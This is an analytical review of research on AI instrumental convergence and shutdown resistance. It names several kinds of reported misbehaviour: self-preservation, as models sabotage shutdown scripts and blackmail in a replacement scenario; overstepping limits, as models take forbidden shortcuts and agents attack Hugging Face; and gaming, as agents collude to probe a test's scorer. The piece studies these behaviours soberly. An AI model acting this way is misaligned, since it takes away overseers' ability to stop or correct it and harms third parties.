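In an experiment by Palisade Research, a model works through a series of maths problems. Partway through, it learns that asking for the next problem will run a script that shuts it down. The researchers count it as resisting if it still answers later problems. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several of them, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to finish the task. Some did so in up to 97% of trials even when the instructions told them not to interfere.

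But the models differed widely. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) suggests that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. It also separates the claim that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations from the much stronger claim that future systems will resist it when the result would be an existential catastrophe.

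The wording of the instructions also has a large effect on resistance. In an earlier post, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Palisade tried increasingly firm instructions, the last of which said that allowing shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction". Clearer wording reduced resistance but did not eliminate it.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a simpler explanation than a drive to survive, which is that the models had two conflicting instructions and couldn't tell which mattered more. The company's interpretability team built its own version of the experiment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each condition. They counted it as complying only if it immediately asked for the next problem:

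- With no advance mention of shutdown, it complied in 7% of runs. Some of the other runs were fairly innocent, such as trying to submit its answers early.
- When the instructions warned that a shutdown message might come and that it must comply, it did so in 84% of runs.
- When they added that this took priority over everything else, and that it should keep asking for problems, it complied in every run.

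When the team told Gemini that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model, it still complied every time. The clarified instructions also ended resistance in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. In a separate control, the team restored the original wording but sent the shutdown message only after the model had submitted its answers. All three models complied in every run.

That control is evidence against imitation, because a model copying stories about AIs that cling to life should sometimes resist shutdown after finishing its work too. The results fit better with a model that is trying to finish the maths problems and treats shutdown as an obstacle. When Gemini failed to comply despite the warning, it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to complete the task or at least avoid losing its progress. But resistance that came from a trained habit of finishing tasks would also stop once the work was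 done, so the control doesn't show whether the model worked out for itself that avoiding shutdown would help it finish or whether training had rewarded something similar.

Ambiguous instructions could explain why a model interfered with its shutdown without appealing to a survival drive, but they don't rule out instrumental reasoning. The model could have put the maths first because its instructions were unclear, then interfered with the shutdown because staying on was useful for finishing the maths.

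Gemini also often wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. Among the runs where it failed to comply, it wondered this in 33% of those without a warning and 89% of those with one. One of the researchers compared this to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game early. A player might well assume that the real puzzle is to get the key anyway, and a model that thinks this way isn't knowingly defying anyone.

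### Useful and useless shortcuts

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) used better controls. They gave ten models seven office-like tasks, such as keeping a cloud service running on a tight budget or saving a machine-learning run before a cost-control system ends it. Each task has an official procedure and a shortcut that the prompt doesn't point out. Some shortcuts gain the model resources, such as credits taken from another team without approval, and others involve tampering with shutdown or maintenance controls.

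The researchers created eight versions of every task and ran each version three times with each model, for a total of 1,680 runs, or 210 per version. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%).

| Condition | Shortcuts taken in 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route works | 4 |
| The same, with monitoring | 6 |
| The same, with a vague policy on the shortcut | 14 |
| The same, with the task described as critical | 4 |
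| The same, with critical stakes and existential framing | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

(Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues state the first and last counts, and the others follow from the total and the differences in rates that they report.)

The two conditions that permitted the shortcut make the cleanest comparison, because they differ only in whether the shortcut was useful. The models almost stopped taking it when it was no longer useful, which blind habit or repeating a familiar story would not explain. Blocking the official route made the shortcut necessary and raised the count from 4 to 37, although the size of this effect is specific to how these tasks work. Raising the stakes made almost no difference, which is some evidence against imitation of dramatic fiction.

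Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also reviewed the 86 cases with help from an AI model and judged that the shortcut served the task in 83 of them. In 78 of those, the tested model's own text linked the shortcut to its objective, and in 74 the tested model had tried the official route first.

This is fairly good evidence for the first explanation, and it directly supports the goal-by-goal reading. The model takes extra credits because they would help it reach its goal of keeping a service running. That goal came from the instructions, so the explanation doesn't depend on counting goals.

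However, an action's usefulness doesn't determine whether a model will take it. All ten models had the same tasks and the same shortcuts, but two Gemini models account for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 account for none. In one task, the official route was blocked and the cloud service was 500 credits short. GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished, as if following the policy were part of its goal. Differences in training most likely explain why the models behaved differently.

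Simple changes to the instructions or the task also made shortcuts much less common. In a small follow-up, the Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked. A reminder of the policy, a clearer statement of its limits, and an approved way to report the problem each cut this to 4 of 18.

The low overall rate does not count against convergence in the way that good generalisation counted against the parody. The models completed about 99% of the tasks when the official route was open, so the shortcut could help them very little, and the goal-by-goal argument gives no reason to expect them to take it.

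### How the rate changes during training

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson examined the role of training in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) by testing OLMo-3-7B-Think, whose developers released many intermediate versions, at several stages. They used InstrumentalEval, a benchmark from Yufei He and colleagues' *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025). It has 76 handwritten scenarios on topics such as evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying and deception, and an AI judge decides whether each response shows this kind of instrumental reasoning.

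After training on example responses, the model showed such reasoning in 19 of the 76 scenarios (25.0%). Training on preferences between responses raised the count to 29. The developers then used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as maths and coding. The count rose to 35 (46.1%) at step 200 of this stage and fell to 9 (11.8%) by the end. A larger version of the model also had a lower rate after reinforcement learning than after the first stage.

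If training a model hard on any objective made it more inclined to seek power, we would expect the rate to keep rising. The fall counts against that idea, but not against the goal-by-goal reading, because staying in operation longer or gaining more resources would rarely help with a single maths problem. The scenarios stayed the same throughout, so the results also show that training can change how often a model reasons this way even when the goal it is given stays the same.

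The evidence for the peak is weaker than the evidence for the later fall. The peak is only six scenarios above the result from preference training, and a second judge agreed with the first on just 55% of responses at that point, compared with 88% at the end. The limit of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) per response may also be a problem. If later training made the model reason for longer, the limit may have cut off some responses before they proposed anything.

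The benchmark also measures models' written responses rather than their actions. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) uses the same scenarios to test how far a short addition to the prompt can raise or lower the rate of convergent responses. A response counts as convergent if it merely proposes or endorses an instrumentally convergent strategy. A model could do this because the scenario invites it, which is hard to distinguish from imitating text. Alparslan and colleagues found that harmful-sounding prompts didn't explain the trend, but a neutral prompt can still resemble the start of a familiar story.

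### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a large number of AI agents on a test of hacking skills. Many of the tasks were accidentally impossible to complete by the permitted method. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The evaluation organisation METR investigated with help from Redwood Research. According to its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seemed to carry out the attack mainly to learn how the test was scored.

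The investigators had AI tools label the motives that 100 of the agents expressed when they joined. The tools labeled 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 66 as seeking shared infrastructure or credentials. They labeled understanding or gaining access to the scorer as the main motive for about 60%. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully.

OpenAI had not told the agents to break into another company's systems, and many of them recognised that this was outside their task. They sought information and access because these looked useful for passing the test, which is close to what Omohundro and Bostrom described. The impossible tasks also resemble the blocked official route in *Instrumental Choices*. But the 700 agents don't count as 700 independent tests of convergence, because they were all trying to pass the same evaluation, even though their individual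 tasks differed, and about 95% of those involved were copies of one model.

The agents often reasoned loosely about means, too. METR found that many had no clear account of how the attack would help and hoped to find something worth sharing. They had already found a way to cheat but believed that the scorer would read the record of their actions and reject the result, a check that OpenAI had not set up.

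Some agents risked or ended their own runs to gather information for the others. Neither a drive for self-preservation nor concern for their own tasks alone easily explains this. Some thought they had little chance of passing anyway, while others wrote that they wanted to help their peers. One researcher told METR that the agents' training had sometimes included collaborating with other agents, which might explain this behaviour, but METR did not investigate how training produced it.

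### Assigned goals and possible goals

A commenter on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* distinguished two kinds of instrumental convergence. In the narrow kind, a model resists shutdown because shutdown would interrupt its current task. In the general kind, training gives the model a tendency to preserve itself whatever its task. The commenter thought the narrow kind was enough to explain the shutdown results.

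Another participant replied that the danger doesn't depend on the general kind, because an AI could work out afresh in each conversation that staying on would help with its goal there, even if no goal carried over to the next. This is the goal-by-goal reading. But the participant then added that convergent means will "almost always" best serve an AI's goals, which is the majority reading.

The experiments don't support that further step. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues designed tasks in which a shortcut would be useful, and Palisade timed the shutdown to interrupt unfinished work. These designs are sensible for studying how models respond to an incentive, but they can't show how many goals create one. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues acknowledge that evidence about particular tasks does not establish convergence across final goals.

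To learn about most assigned goals, we could sample the requests people make and check how often more resources or continued operation would help. This wouldn't require the principle of indifference, but the result wouldn't extend to most possible goals, since people will only ever assign a tiny fraction of them.

The two participants also disagreed about how much it helps to have people choose the goals. The first thought that if developers can state a constraint in plain language and have it override everything else, the worst long-term instrumental goals become much easier to avoid. The second expected that an instruction about shutdown would not prevent other harmful means, and that instrumental reasoning would grow stronger as developers train models on longer tasks. DeepMind's clarified instructions worked for the one behaviour they addressed, which is consistent with both views.

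These experiments are also poor evidence about hidden goals. If the instruction to finish a task explains why a model interferes with shutdown, we don't need to suppose that it has a further goal of its own. Good behaviour doesn't rule out a hidden goal either, because a schemer that suspected it was being tested would comply. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found only 11 runs in which a model clearly mentioned that it might be in a test, but a model can suspect this without writing it down.

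One commenter raised a finding that is harder to explain by assigned goals. In 2025, Anthropic placed models in a fictional company and told them that another model would replace them. Most resorted to blackmail even without an explicit goal, and even when they were told that the replacement had the same goals. An agent that cared only about the company's work would have little reason to resist being replaced by such a model. Some models asserted that self-preservation was critical, while others doubted the description of the new model. Anthropic suspected a combination of a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the setup. It also seems possible that the models were imitating fiction, where a threatened AI with damaging information about an executive is a familiar sort of plot.

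Another commenter suggested giving a model its goal through further training instead of the prompt, then testing whether it resists shutdown. Repeating this with many different goals would make the experiment more like the ones on generalisation, because the goals would come from training. But researchers would still choose which goals to aim for, so the results would not show which goals training produces unintentionally.
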